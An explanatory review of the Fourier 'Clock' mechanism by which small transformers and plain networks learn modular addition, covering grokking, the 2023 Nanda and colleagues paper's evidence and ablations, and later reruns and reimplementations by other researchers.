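# Independent reproductions of the Fourier mechanism for modular addition in neural networks

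## Modular addition, grokking and Fourier analysis

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number p (the modulus) and keeping the remainder. It has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a neural network's weights what algorithm it has learned. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported that a small network trained on this task turns numbers into angles and adds them with trigonometric identities, a method now known as the Clock algorithm. They also proposed progress measures, quantities meant to show the mechanism growing before the network's performance jumps. Because the claim is unusually exact and the network is tiny, other researchers could test it in many ways. Following their work requires some arithmetic, a rough idea of how two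 kinds of network are built, and a little Fourier analysis.

### The task and its table

Adding hours on a clock face is modular addition with p = 12. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, by a Google team (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), gives the example that five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. With p = 113, the modulus in the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 − 113 = 37.

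Both inputs run from 0 to p − 1, so there are p² possible pairs, or 12,769 when p is 113. The experimenter trains the network on a random subset of these pairs and tests it on the rest. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested on the remaining 8,940 or so.

Nothing in the data marks the inputs as numbers. The network receives each input as a "one-hot" vector, a list of p entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 in the slot for that symbol, so at the start 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare the task to solving a Sudoku, because the network has to fill in the blanks of a table from the cells it has seen. A big enough network can memorise the training cells, but that doesn't help it fill in the blanks. High accuracy on the test cells therefore means that the network has found some rule, and researchers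 look inside the network to find out which one.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave grokking its name. They trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters on tables for a dozen operations, including addition and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations of five objects. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the division table and got nearly all of those cells right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely moved until step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

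The team deliberately exaggerated the delay in that run by switching off weight decay, to show how late generalisation can come. Most of their other experiments used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only if reducing the training loss keeps pushing it back up. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and here it is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. On the permutation task, the network needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the other changes the team tried.

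Generalisation also depends heavily on the amount of training data. With 25 to 30 per cent of the permutation table for training, removing another 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together, so there is no grokking. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even with 95 per cent of the table.

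Pearce and colleagues also found that grokking needs the right conditions. They trained over a thousand small networks on a different toy task, deciding whether the first three digits of a binary string contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, a network memorises the training data but never generalises. With more, it memorises first and generalises later. With more still, training and test loss fall together, and with too much, the network learns nothing. Grokking is weaker outside such toy tasks. *Omnigrok* (2022) describes it on images, film reviews and molecules, but in a slightly non-standard set-up and with a less dramatic jump.

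Power and colleagues also found an early hint of the mechanism. They plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition in two dimensions and drew a line from each number to the number 8 larger. The lines formed a circle.

### Two kinds of network

Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer that takes three symbols as input: a, b and an equals sign. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers, and the network adds a second list that marks the symbol's position. Each of the four attention heads then computes weights that sum to 1 and uses them to mix information from a and b into the position of the equals sign.

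A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 neurons follows attention. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation, and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0. The unembedding matrix then produces 113 logits, one for each candidate answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Attention and MLP layers both read from and add to a running total, which the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability articles, calls the residual stream.

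The simpler design has no attention. Pearce and colleagues trained one with p = 67 and 24 neurons. It looks up a column of 24 numbers for a and another for b in an input matrix, adds the two columns, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output matrix to get the logits. The two matrices hold 3,216 numbers in total. They call this a one-layer network because it has one layer of neurons, while other authors count the weight matrices and call the same design a two-layer network.

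The two designs differ in how they could do trigonometry. In a transformer, both the attention weights and the values they multiply depend on the inputs, so a head can multiply a function of a by a function of b. A plain network only adds the two columns, so any product has to come from the ReLU's nonlinearity.

### Fourier analysis on the numbers 0 to p − 1

Take any list of p values, one for each number a from 0 to p − 1. It might be the first row of the embedding matrix, say. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites the list as a constant plus a sum of waves:

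f(a) = C + Σ [A_k cos(w_k a) + B_k sin(w_k a)], with w_k = 2πk/p.

The frequency k is the whole number of cycles the wave completes as a goes from 0 to p. For odd p, k only needs to run from 1 to (p − 1)/2, because frequency p − k gives the same waves as frequency k, apart from a change of sign in the sine. A_k is the sum of the list's entries, each multiplied by cos(w_k a), scaled by 2/p. B_k is the same with sine in place of cosine. With p = 113, there are 56 frequencies with two coefficients each, plus the constant. These 113 numbers are enough to describe any list of 113 entries, so the transform loses no information.

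The Fourier transform is useful because some lists of coefficients are sparse, meaning that a few coefficients are large and the others are close to zero. Nanda and colleagues expected a memorised table to spread over the whole range of frequencies. A network that has stored numbers as positions on a circle will have large coefficients at only a few frequencies.

For example, when p = 7, the numbers 0 to 6 sit at seven evenly spaced points on a circle. At frequency 1 they are in their usual order, 51.4 degrees apart. At frequency 2 each number is 102.9 degrees past the previous one, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. At both frequencies, adding numbers modulo 7 means adding their angles. For 3 + 5 at frequency 1, the angles 154.3 and 257.1 sum to 411.4 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. At frequency 2, the angles 308.6 and 154.3 sum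 to 462.9 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9 degrees, which is also the position of 1 at that frequency.

To choose an answer, score each candidate c by cos(w_k(a + b − c)). The score reaches 1 only when c is correct.

| Candidate c for 3 + 5 | Angle at k = 1 | Angle at k = 2 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 51.4° | 102.9° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
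| 2 | 102.9° | 205.7° | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 154.3° | 308.6° | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 205.7° | 51.4° | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 257.1° | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 308.6° | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. With both it leads by 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. A large modulus makes this more pressing. Nanda and colleagues work out that with p = 113 and frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost a tie with the correct one. At frequency 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, and the tie is gone. (Numbers 8 apart are neighbours on the circle at frequency 14. The circle that Power and colleagues drew in steps of 8 fits the same pattern with a different modulus.)

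A neuron or a logit depends on a and b together, so its values fill a table and not a list. The two-dimensional transform handles this by multiplying each wave in a by each wave in b, counting the constant as a wave, which gives p² products for p² cells. Four of them use the same frequency k for both inputs. Write α for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b, and the addition formulas combine those four:

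cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = cos α sin β + sin α cos β

Any quantity that depends only on a + b modulo p consists of these matched products, plus perhaps a constant. If a network's logits use five frequencies in this way, twenty of the 12,769 coefficients account for nearly all of the logits. This sparsity is good evidence that the network works with circles, though two networks could use the same frequencies and combine them by different steps.

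### Checking a proposed mechanism

One of two checks that recur throughout this literature is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which measures how well a formula matches something in the network, such as a neuron's activation over all pairs of inputs. It equals 1 minus the ratio of unexplained variance to total variance, so a perfect formula scores 100 per cent. Even when the FVE is high, the network could be relying on the few per cent of variance that the formula misses.

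Ablation directly tests whether a network relies on one part of its computation by removing or replacing that part and measuring how much worse the network performs. Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* that there is no agreed way to do this. Some researchers replace the missing part with zeros, while others add random noise. The choice can change the measured loss. When Nanda and colleagues ablated the skip connection that carries information past the MLP, the loss rose from 2.4 · 10⁻⁷ to 9.12 · 10⁻⁷ with zeros and to 7.25 · 10⁻⁷ with the connection's average value. Both losses are tiny and accuracy did not change, so they treated the connection as unimportant. Replacing the attention heads with zeros raised the loss to 24.3, compared with about 4.7 for guessing evenly among 113 answers.

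### Four kinds of reproduction

Computer scientists have no settled vocabulary for repeating one another's work. When a team writes its own code for a published experiment, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls this a test of whether the result is "robust". Under the definitions in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a team that succeeds has "replicated" the result. Until that year, the ACM called this "reproduced". Plain descriptions are safer, and four of them cover the work on modular addition.

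The easiest way to reproduce the result is to rerun the original code. Nanda and colleagues published a notebook with their code and trained models, so anyone can do this. A rerun with new random seeds can expose a lucky result, which is a real risk. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an experiment in which 16 identical training runs of one small network ended with accuracies from 8.6 to 99.0 per cent. But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. The same paper describes a study that claimed to detect suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91 per cent accuracy. Rerunning its code would have given the same figure, but other researchers found that information from the test data had leaked into the choice of features, and the study was eventually withdrawn.

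A fresh reimplementation starts from the published description. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, attempted this for 255 papers without looking at the original code and succeeded with 162. Desai and colleagues consider it the stricter test, because rebuilding an experiment requires thinking through its design, which makes a flaw more likely to be noticed. Reimplementation can also reveal a condition that nobody knew was important. When Pearce and colleagues trained the two matrices of their plain network directly, the network did not generalise, even with weight decay. It generalised only when they built at least one matrix as the product of two others.

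In a reanalysis of released models, researchers examine the original weights with different tools. Random variation between training runs doesn't affect the comparison, so this is the cleanest way to test whether a different formula describes the same neurons better. It can't show whether a new training run would produce such neurons again.

An extension changes the setting, such as the architecture, the task or the way the network learns. Desai and colleagues place extensions at the top of their hierarchy and hold that an extension's findings should generally take precedence over those of a plain reproduction. That seems too simple for claims about mechanisms. If a network without attention adds in some other way, the original account of the transformer may still be correct, but it applies to fewer networks than people hoped.

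All four are more convincing when the people doing them are independent of the original team. Shared code carries over its bugs, and shared authors carry over their ideas about what to look for and what counts as a good fit. Raff excluded any paper whose code he had seen before his attempt succeeded, and any paper by an adviser, co-worker or close friend. Some evidence supports this caution, though it comes from education research. The American Educational Research Association's release *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014) gives success rates of 88.7 per cent when authors replicated their own finding in the same publication, 70.6 per cent when a new publication had at least one author in common, and 54 per cent when the team was entirely new. Some of that gap may come from authors preferring to publish their own successes.

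The work by Pearce and colleagues is only partly independent of that by Nanda and colleagues. The two groups share no authors, and Pearce and colleagues trained a different network with a different modulus, but they thank Neel Nanda in their acknowledgements for help with the piece.

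## The original result of 2023

Nanda and Lieberum (2022) first described the Clock algorithm in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Lieberum had found that a one-layer transformer could grok modular arithmetic without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates analysis, and had noticed strongly periodic patterns in its weights and activations. Nanda then worked out the algorithm. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that this took a week and a half of staring at the weights and another week or two of refinement, and that a researcher at DeepMind had independently found the same algorithm.

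Chan, Smith and Steinhardt joined Nanda and Lieberum for the paper, which adds results for networks with other random seeds, sizes and moduli. The International Conference on Learning Representations gave it an oral presentation in 2023 as one of its top 25 per cent of papers.

Nanda and colleagues claim to have fully reverse engineered the network. According to them, it stores numbers as points on a few circles, multiplies sines and cosines to get the angle of the sum, and uses its output weights to turn that angle into a score for each answer. They also claim that every generalising small transformer they trained with weight decay uses some version of this algorithm. These claims can be tested separately, so a later experiment could confirm that the network stores numbers on circles and still contradict the claim that it multiplies sines and cosines.

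### The training run

Most of the evidence comes from a single trained network, which Nanda and colleagues call the mainline model. It is the one-layer transformer described above, with p = 113, trained on 30 per cent of the pairs. They used AdamW, a common optimiser, with a high weight decay of 1. Training was full-batch, so each epoch was a single step that used all the training pairs.

The network they analysed was a snapshot from epoch 40,000 of a 50,000-epoch training run. Its loss was 2.41 · 10⁻⁷, so it typically gave the right answer a probability of about 99.99998 per cent. At around epoch 43,000, the test loss rose slightly and the attention heads began attending to the equals sign, which they had previously ignored. Nanda had no explanation for this and used the earlier snapshot, judging the later change not to be central to grokking.

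### From two numbers to 113 scores

In the first step, the embedding matrix supplies cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for the first number, and the same for the second, at each of five key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Because the embedding is a lookup table, the network only has to store each sine's value at 113 points, which is no harder than storing any other list of 113 numbers.

Next, the attention heads and the MLP multiply these values together and combine the products by the addition formulas given earlier, to get cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)). The multiplication is the hard part, because a and b both vary with the input and a matrix can't multiply two varying quantities together. (The paper's text has a misprint in the first product of the cosine formula.)

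The last step needs only a matrix. Each logit belongs to one fixed candidate c, so cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that the output weights can store. The network uses them to compute

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

and adds up the results for the five frequencies, each with its own weight.

For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the number 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1 degrees. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The formulas give −0.864 for the cosine of the sum and −0.504 for its sine, which is the point at 210.3 degrees. The correct answer, 37, is at that point, so it scores 1. The number 45 is at 207.1 degrees, so it scores 0.998.

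### Why the network needs several frequencies

That near-tie is the previous section's example of an answer that is wrong by 8. Every frequency has a near-tie like the one at frequency 14. Because 113 is prime, each frequency places all 113 numbers at separate, evenly spaced points, so some wrong answer always lies one step of 3.2 degrees from the right one. The right answer's lead is then about 0.0015. A loss as low as the mainline model's requires a lead of roughly 15, so a network with one frequency would have to multiply its wave by nearly 10,000. Weight decay penalizes the large weights this would take.

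The wrong answers closest to the right one differ from frequency to frequency. The table gives the cosine at each key frequency for the right answer and for answers off by 8 or 16. The last column combines the frequencies with equal weights.

| Answer wrong by | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
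| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 lowers the score of an answer that is off by 8 but barely lowers that of one off by 16, which frequency 52 lowers more. The paper prints −0.56 for frequency 52's value at 16, apparently a slip. With equal weights, no wrong answer scores above 2.59, so the right answer leads by at least 2.41. Multiplying the waves by about 6 is then enough. The argument explains why a network would use several frequencies, but not why this one uses these five. Nanda and Lieberum describe both the choice and the number of frequencies as arbitrary, as far as they could tell.

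### How attention multiplies

An attention head can multiply because it scales each token's value by an attention weight. From the equals sign, each head attends to a, b and the equals sign itself, which gets only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of the attention. If a gets a share A, then b gets close to 1 − A, and the head outputs approximately A · V(a) + (1 − A) · V(b), where V is a lookup table of the head's values for each number.

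The share A comes from a second lookup table, C, which gives each number a score. The softmax, the function that turns scores into shares, reduces here to an S-shaped curve in the difference C(a) − C(b). In the mainline model the curve behaves almost like a straight line, which explains 97.5 per cent of its variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the curve with the best-fitting line, the loss even fell slightly, from 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 · 10⁻⁷. So A is roughly ½ + E · (C(a) − C(b)) for some constant E, and the head's output is roughly

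½ (V(a) + V(b)) + E · (C(a) − C(b)) · (V(a) − V(b)).

Multiplying out the second part gives terms such as C(a) · V(b), a function of one input times a function of the other. In each head, C is close to a wave at a single frequency, with fits between 92 and 99 per cent. If V is a wave at the same frequency, these terms are the products in the addition formulas.

Two of the four heads work this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The remaining two both have scores at frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so when one gives a share A of its attention to the first number, the other gives it 1 − A. Their value tables are nearly identical, so the products cancel and their outputs sum to about V(a) + V(b). Together, these two heads therefore supply the sines and cosines at all five frequencies a second time. Nanda and colleagues guess that weight decay keeps the embedding small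 and that the network uses these two heads to amplify it.

On this account, attention forms products at only two of the five frequencies, so the ReLU neurons have to form the products at the other three, 14, 41 and 42. Nanda and Lieberum found this surprising, since attention is the obvious place for a transformer to multiply.

### Four lines of evidence

The first line of evidence is that the weights are sparse in the Fourier basis. A Fourier transform of the embedding matrix has large components at only a handful of the 56 frequencies. The matrix that maps neurons to logits, which the paper calls W_L, is similarly sparse. It consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine in c for each of the five key frequencies. The algorithm predicts this sparsity, but so do other algorithms that use circles.

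The second line tests the addition formulas more directly. Each of the ten directions in W_L reads off one weighted sum of the 512 neurons. According to the algorithm, that sum should be cos(w_k(a + b)) or sin(w_k(a + b)) over all 12,769 pairs. A single term of this form explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the mainline model. The clearest illustration comes from another seed, where the direction for the cosine at frequency 2 reads

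147.4 cos(w₂a) cos(w₂b) − 145.8 sin(w₂a) sin(w₂b).

The formula requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign. The fitting does not impose this relationship, but their sizes differ by about 1 per cent. In the mainline model, a weighted sum of the five cosines cos(w_k(a + b − c)) also explains 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

The third line of evidence comes from individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a constant, the four single waves and the four products at one key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6 per cent), the best frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. These neurons form clusters by frequency, and each cluster contributes only its own frequency to the logits. For instance, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 contribute only a cosine and a sine at that frequency.

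A single neuron is much messier than the algorithm suggests. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* gives the fit for neuron 0, at frequency 42. With α for w₄₂a and β for w₄₂b, its activation is approximately

109 − 39(cos α + cos β) − 76(sin α + sin β) + 36(cos α sin β + sin α cos β) − 10 cos α cos β + 38 sin α sin β.

The products can be regrouped as 36 sin(α + β) − 24 cos(α + β) + 14 cos(α − β). The last term depends on the difference of the two numbers, so it does not help find their sum, and neither do the single waves. The clean formula appears only after W_L adds up the whole cluster and the unwanted terms cancel. A good fit to one neuron therefore shows that the neuron works at one frequency, but it is much weaker evidence for the Clock algorithm.

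The fourth line consists of ablations, which replace parts of the computation with what the algorithm says they should be.

| Change to the mainline model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 well-fitted neurons with their formulas | 2.48 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the 40 logit components at key frequencies | 7.24 · 10⁻⁸ |
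| Keep only the ten directions that W_L reads | 1.19 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

A crude approximation normally makes a network worse, but here discarding everything outside the formula cut the loss by as much as 77 per cent, which suggests that the discarded part was noise. All of these losses are tiny, though, and a network with a loss of 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ was already making no mistakes. The last row of the table is stronger evidence, because without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing evenly, which gives a loss of about 4.7. The paper's two progress measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, are based on these ablations.

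In the AXRP interview, Nanda called the procedure for removing a wave such as cos(w_k(a + b)) from a neuron somewhat weird, and thought it reasonable to take issue with it. The researchers run all 12,769 pairs through the network, collect the neuron's activations in a table and subtract the wave from the table. They don't alter an input and trace the effects through the network. The procedure can show that the later layers depend on a signal of a certain shape, but not how the earlier layers made that signal.

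### Other seeds and other settings

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the mainline settings and different random seeds. All four had sparse weights, but at different frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31 in the first; 40, 44 and 53 in the second; 31, 45, 49 and 52 in the third; and 17, 32, 42 and 51 in the fourth. Each uses only three or four frequencies, and none has all of the mainline model's. A single cosine or sine of the sum explains 92.7 to 99.3 per cent of the variance along each direction that W_L reads. Removing the key frequencies raises the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies lowers it from about 2 · 10⁻⁷ to about 6 · 10⁻⁸.

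The appendix then reports experiments that vary the amount of training data, the number of layers, the modulus and the form of regularisation (methods that discourage memorising, such as weight decay). One alternative to weight decay was dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. The table summarises the 27 networks for which the paper reports fits.

| Setting | Networks | Key frequencies | Variance explained in the logits | Variance explained along W_L's directions (average per network) |
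|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 90% of pairs for training | 6 | 2 to 5 | 63.9 to 99.0% | 83.3 to 98.9% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3 to 5 | 84.0 to 91.8% | 71.9 to 95.2% |
| p = 53, weight decay 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 88.5 to 98.2% | 90.2 to 98.3% |
| p = 109 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 95.2 to 98.5% | 94.7 to 98.1% |
| Dropout, 20% of neurons | 3 | 8 or 9 | 71.3 to 74.2% | 65.0 to 71.4% |
| Dropout, 50% of neurons | 3 | 5 to 7 | 86.1 to 89.4% | 85.6 to 88.9% |

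Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalises correctly implements "some variation" of the algorithm. The evidence is as good for p = 109 as for the mainline model, but it is weaker for some of the other networks. One network, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, uses only frequencies 38 and 41, and the cosine formula leaves more than a third of the variance in its logits unexplained. The formula fits the two-layer networks less well than the one-layer ones, and the dropout networks don't have sparse embeddings. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation and that these networks may have needed longer training.

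A Clock formula fit that explains 80 to 90 per cent of the variance is also less decisive than it looks. The Pizza algorithm, a rival account reported later in 2023, predicts logits with an extra factor of |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. If a network followed that formula exactly, the Clock formula would still explain about 81 per cent of the variance in its logits, because the extra factor only changes the height of the same wave. The mainline model's 95 per cent is well above that figure, but several networks in the table are not.

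In the appendix runs, grokking occurred only in a narrow range of settings, while the Fourier solution also appeared well outside that range. Networks trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the pairs grokked. Those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised straight away and still arrived at circles and sums of cosines. Those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Grokking also depended on the modulus. At p = 53, networks with the usual weight decay of 1 never generalised, and the team had to raise it to 5. At p = 401, where 30 per cent of the table is about 48,000 pairs, the network generalised immediately at every weight decay the team tried.

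Nanda also tried a plain 256-neuron network without attention. According to the 2022 post, it learned the same algorithm, with the nonlinearity doing all the multiplication, but formed a cluster of three to seven neurons for each of the 56 frequencies. This was an early sign that the transformer's use of only a handful of key frequencies might be due to its architecture and training rather than the task.

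### What the evidence leaves loose

The largest gap is in the MLP. The paper describes what goes into the neurons and what comes out, and it shows that the output contains the right products. It doesn't show how a ReLU, which only cuts off negative values, makes a product out of a sum. The 2022 post offers one approximation:

ReLU(0.5 + cos α + cos β) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos α + 0.695 cos β + 0.43 cos α cos β.

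The last term is a product, so the idea is plausible. But the fit covers only one offset and one pair of waves, and it gives only one of the four products. The post calls the full details highly convoluted and leaves them to its notebook.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the MLP remained a black box, because the only way to confirm the 2023 description was to run every possible input through it. By that paper's standard, such a check shows no understanding of how the layer works internally. The criticism comes partly from the original team, since Lawrence Chan is an author of both papers. It seems right about the MLP, though the account of the attention heads does get from the weights to the products step by step. The stronger description has nevertheless persisted. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which extends the analysis to modular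 multiplication, credits the 2023 paper with having fully reverse-engineered the algorithm.

No single frequency fits 79 of the neurons well. Nanda and colleagues left these untouched when they replaced the other 433 with formulas, so that ablation doesn't test them. The stricter ablation does cover them, and it lowered the loss, so the network evidently doesn't need whatever they contribute outside the formula. Their purpose is still unclear. The post mentions a group of neurons with no particular frequency that fire on every input, so the ReLU has no effect on them. Nanda was not sure why the network has this group, or why the embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the network's neurons don't use.

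The paper also does not explain why a neuron settles on one frequency. Theoretical work has since addressed this question, mostly in simpler networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network, with the winner depending on their strength and alignment at the start of training. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with one neuron can train without settling on a single frequency.

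The sample is small. Five networks were trained with the mainline settings, and all five gave the same result. If 45 per cent of such training runs produced a different algorithm, five runs in a row would still give that result about one time in twenty. The appendix covers more settings, but with no more than five networks in each. The same team also chose the formula and judged the fits. In the 2022 post, Nanda wrote that he had looked at several models, "but not exhaustively", and suggested training many more seeds to check how consistent the results were.

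## Reruns and reimplementations of the original transformer

Repeating the 2023 experiment takes little computing time. One of the networks described below trained in about two minutes on a graphics processor, and another in 21. Nanda and colleagues also supply their training code and analysis notebook. Still, few people have published a repeat on the same kind of transformer, and several of those who did were learning the field.

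No formal reproducibility report on the original paper appears to exist. Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), in *[Re] “Towards Understanding Grokking”*, wrote one for the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which volunteers try to repeat published results, but it covers a different grokking paper. For modular addition, there is a set of videos, a course exercise, some reading notes, a blog post, two models posted online with short descriptions, and a conference paper that shares two authors with the original.

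### The authors' walkthrough and the ARENA exercise

*Paper Replication Walkthrough* presents three videos in which Nanda and Jess Smith, both authors of the 2023 paper, code a replication. They train a network and see it grok, recover the trigonometric circuit from its activations and weights, and then follow the progress measures through training. This reimplementation shows that the procedure works more than once, but it isn't independent, because both of them knew what to look for and which tests would find it.

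ARENA, a training course for people who want to work on AI safety, offers the same analysis as an optional exercise. Dani Balcells and Régis Schiavi took it up after studying the course at the Recurse Center, a retreat for programmers. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, calls their project a replication, but they reanalysed a released network instead of training a new one. Their notebook downloads a saved training run and opens the snapshot from epoch 40,000. The network's key frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and 433 of its neurons pass the 85 per cent threshold, 44 of them at frequency 14. These figures all match the mainline model, so the file almost certainly contains that model. Balcells credits Nanda with most of the code for the part on training.

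Balcells removed the neurons of one frequency at a time. The loss rose from 2.0 · 10⁻⁷ to 0.0002 without frequency 14 and to 0.024 without frequency 52, with the other three in between. These increases, all roughly a thousandfold or more, fit the 2023 claim that every key frequency matters. But even a loss of 0.024 corresponds to a probability of about 98 per cent for the right answer, so this network can add quite well with any four of its five frequencies.

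In the notebook, Balcells also tested the 79 neurons that no single frequency fits well. Trimming each of the other 433 neurons to its own frequency gave a loss of 1.87 · 10⁻⁷, slightly lower than the untouched network's. Removing the 79 as well raised the loss sixfold, to 1.12 · 10⁻⁶. They evidently contribute something, although the loss is still very small without them.

Balcells did not fully follow the argument for the multiplication step in the MLP and accepted it as a "small leap of faith". The ARENA materials give the same kind of approximation as the 2022 post and call the argument "handwavey". The original paper did not argue this step rigorously either, and the exercise leaves that gap open for its students.

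Feucht's notes, *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, compare the paper's text with its code. The paper refers to a two-dimensional Fourier transform, while the code builds each product of waves by hand and measures how much of it the data contain. This discrepancy is harmless, because the two procedures give the same coefficients apart from scaling. Feucht also found no code for the plot of how well a single frequency fits each neuron, which is the source of the figure of 433 neurons. This gap could have mattered more, but the published code in the Balcells notebook gives exactly the same number.

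Feucht also doubted whether the network uses the trigonometric identities. The fits show that the MLP's output contains the angle of a + b, but any network that adds correctly must represent the sum in some form by that point. This objection applies more to the MLP than to the attention heads. In a later self-review posted under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda wrote that the team did not fully understand some details of the model, and that people often overrate the result.

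### Newly trained networks

Three projects trained new transformers with p = 113, and none lists an original author. The most informative is 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a model card (the description that accompanies a downloadable model) on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. 575-lab appears to have written its own code, because its snapshots are in a format made for the software framework JAX, while Nanda and colleagues used PyTorch. The project kept the original layer sizes, learning rate and weight decay, but dropped the biases, which are constants that the original MLP adds to its weighted sums.

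The network fitted its training pairs by epoch 136 and passed 90 per cent test accuracy at epoch 10,017, close to the original's roughly 10,000 epochs. A second network, with p = 53, reached 90 per cent test accuracy at epoch 1,637 with a weight decay of 1, whereas Nanda and colleagues had to use 5 at this modulus. 575-lab trained on half of the table, which probably explains the difference.

Four frequencies (21, 26, 34 and 44) account for 92 per cent of the embedding of the p = 113 network. When 575-lab plotted the embedding with principal component analysis, a common method that picks out the directions along which the points vary most, the plot looked like a shapeless cloud before, during and after training. The network has four circles of similar size, and the best two directions hold only 30 per cent of the variance, so the plot mixes all four. 575-lab saw clean circles only when it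 looked at the plane of one frequency at a time. Between 97.6 and 99.6 per cent of the signal in each plane was at that plane's frequency, against a baseline of about 50 per cent.

The circle for frequency 34 was clean by epoch 4,100, less than halfway to the jump in test accuracy, and the other three were clean between epochs 8,400 and 10,300. Frequency 6 grew to 2.8 per cent of the embedding by epoch 9,000 and then almost disappeared.

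575-lab had already trained a p = 113 network with the same settings, seed and training pairs. That network kept frequency 6 alongside the other four and ended with a test accuracy of 99.84 per cent instead of 100. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding, which can vary between runs because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order each time. These tiny differences grow over 40,000 training steps.

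The overlap between the two networks' frequencies is more striking than the difference, although the card's conclusion that the seed does not determine the frequencies is strictly correct. A network that picked five of the 56 frequencies at random would have about a 1 in 73,000 chance of including a given four. The starting weights and training pairs therefore seem to determine most of the choice, which agrees with the competition between frequencies that *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes in simpler networks.

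575-lab's card covers only the embedding. Another Hugging Face card, *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, covers more of the network but gives fewer figures. Its network, built with Nanda's library TransformerLens, generalised between epochs 13,300 and 16,600 and uses frequencies 9, 33, 36, 38 and 55. About 85 per cent of its neurons are each well explained by a single frequency, almost the same share as in the mainline model. The card says that the logits and progress measures agree with the 2023 paper, but it gives no values for them. It also contains at least one error, because it says the network has 2.5 million parameters when the dimensions it lists give about 226,000.

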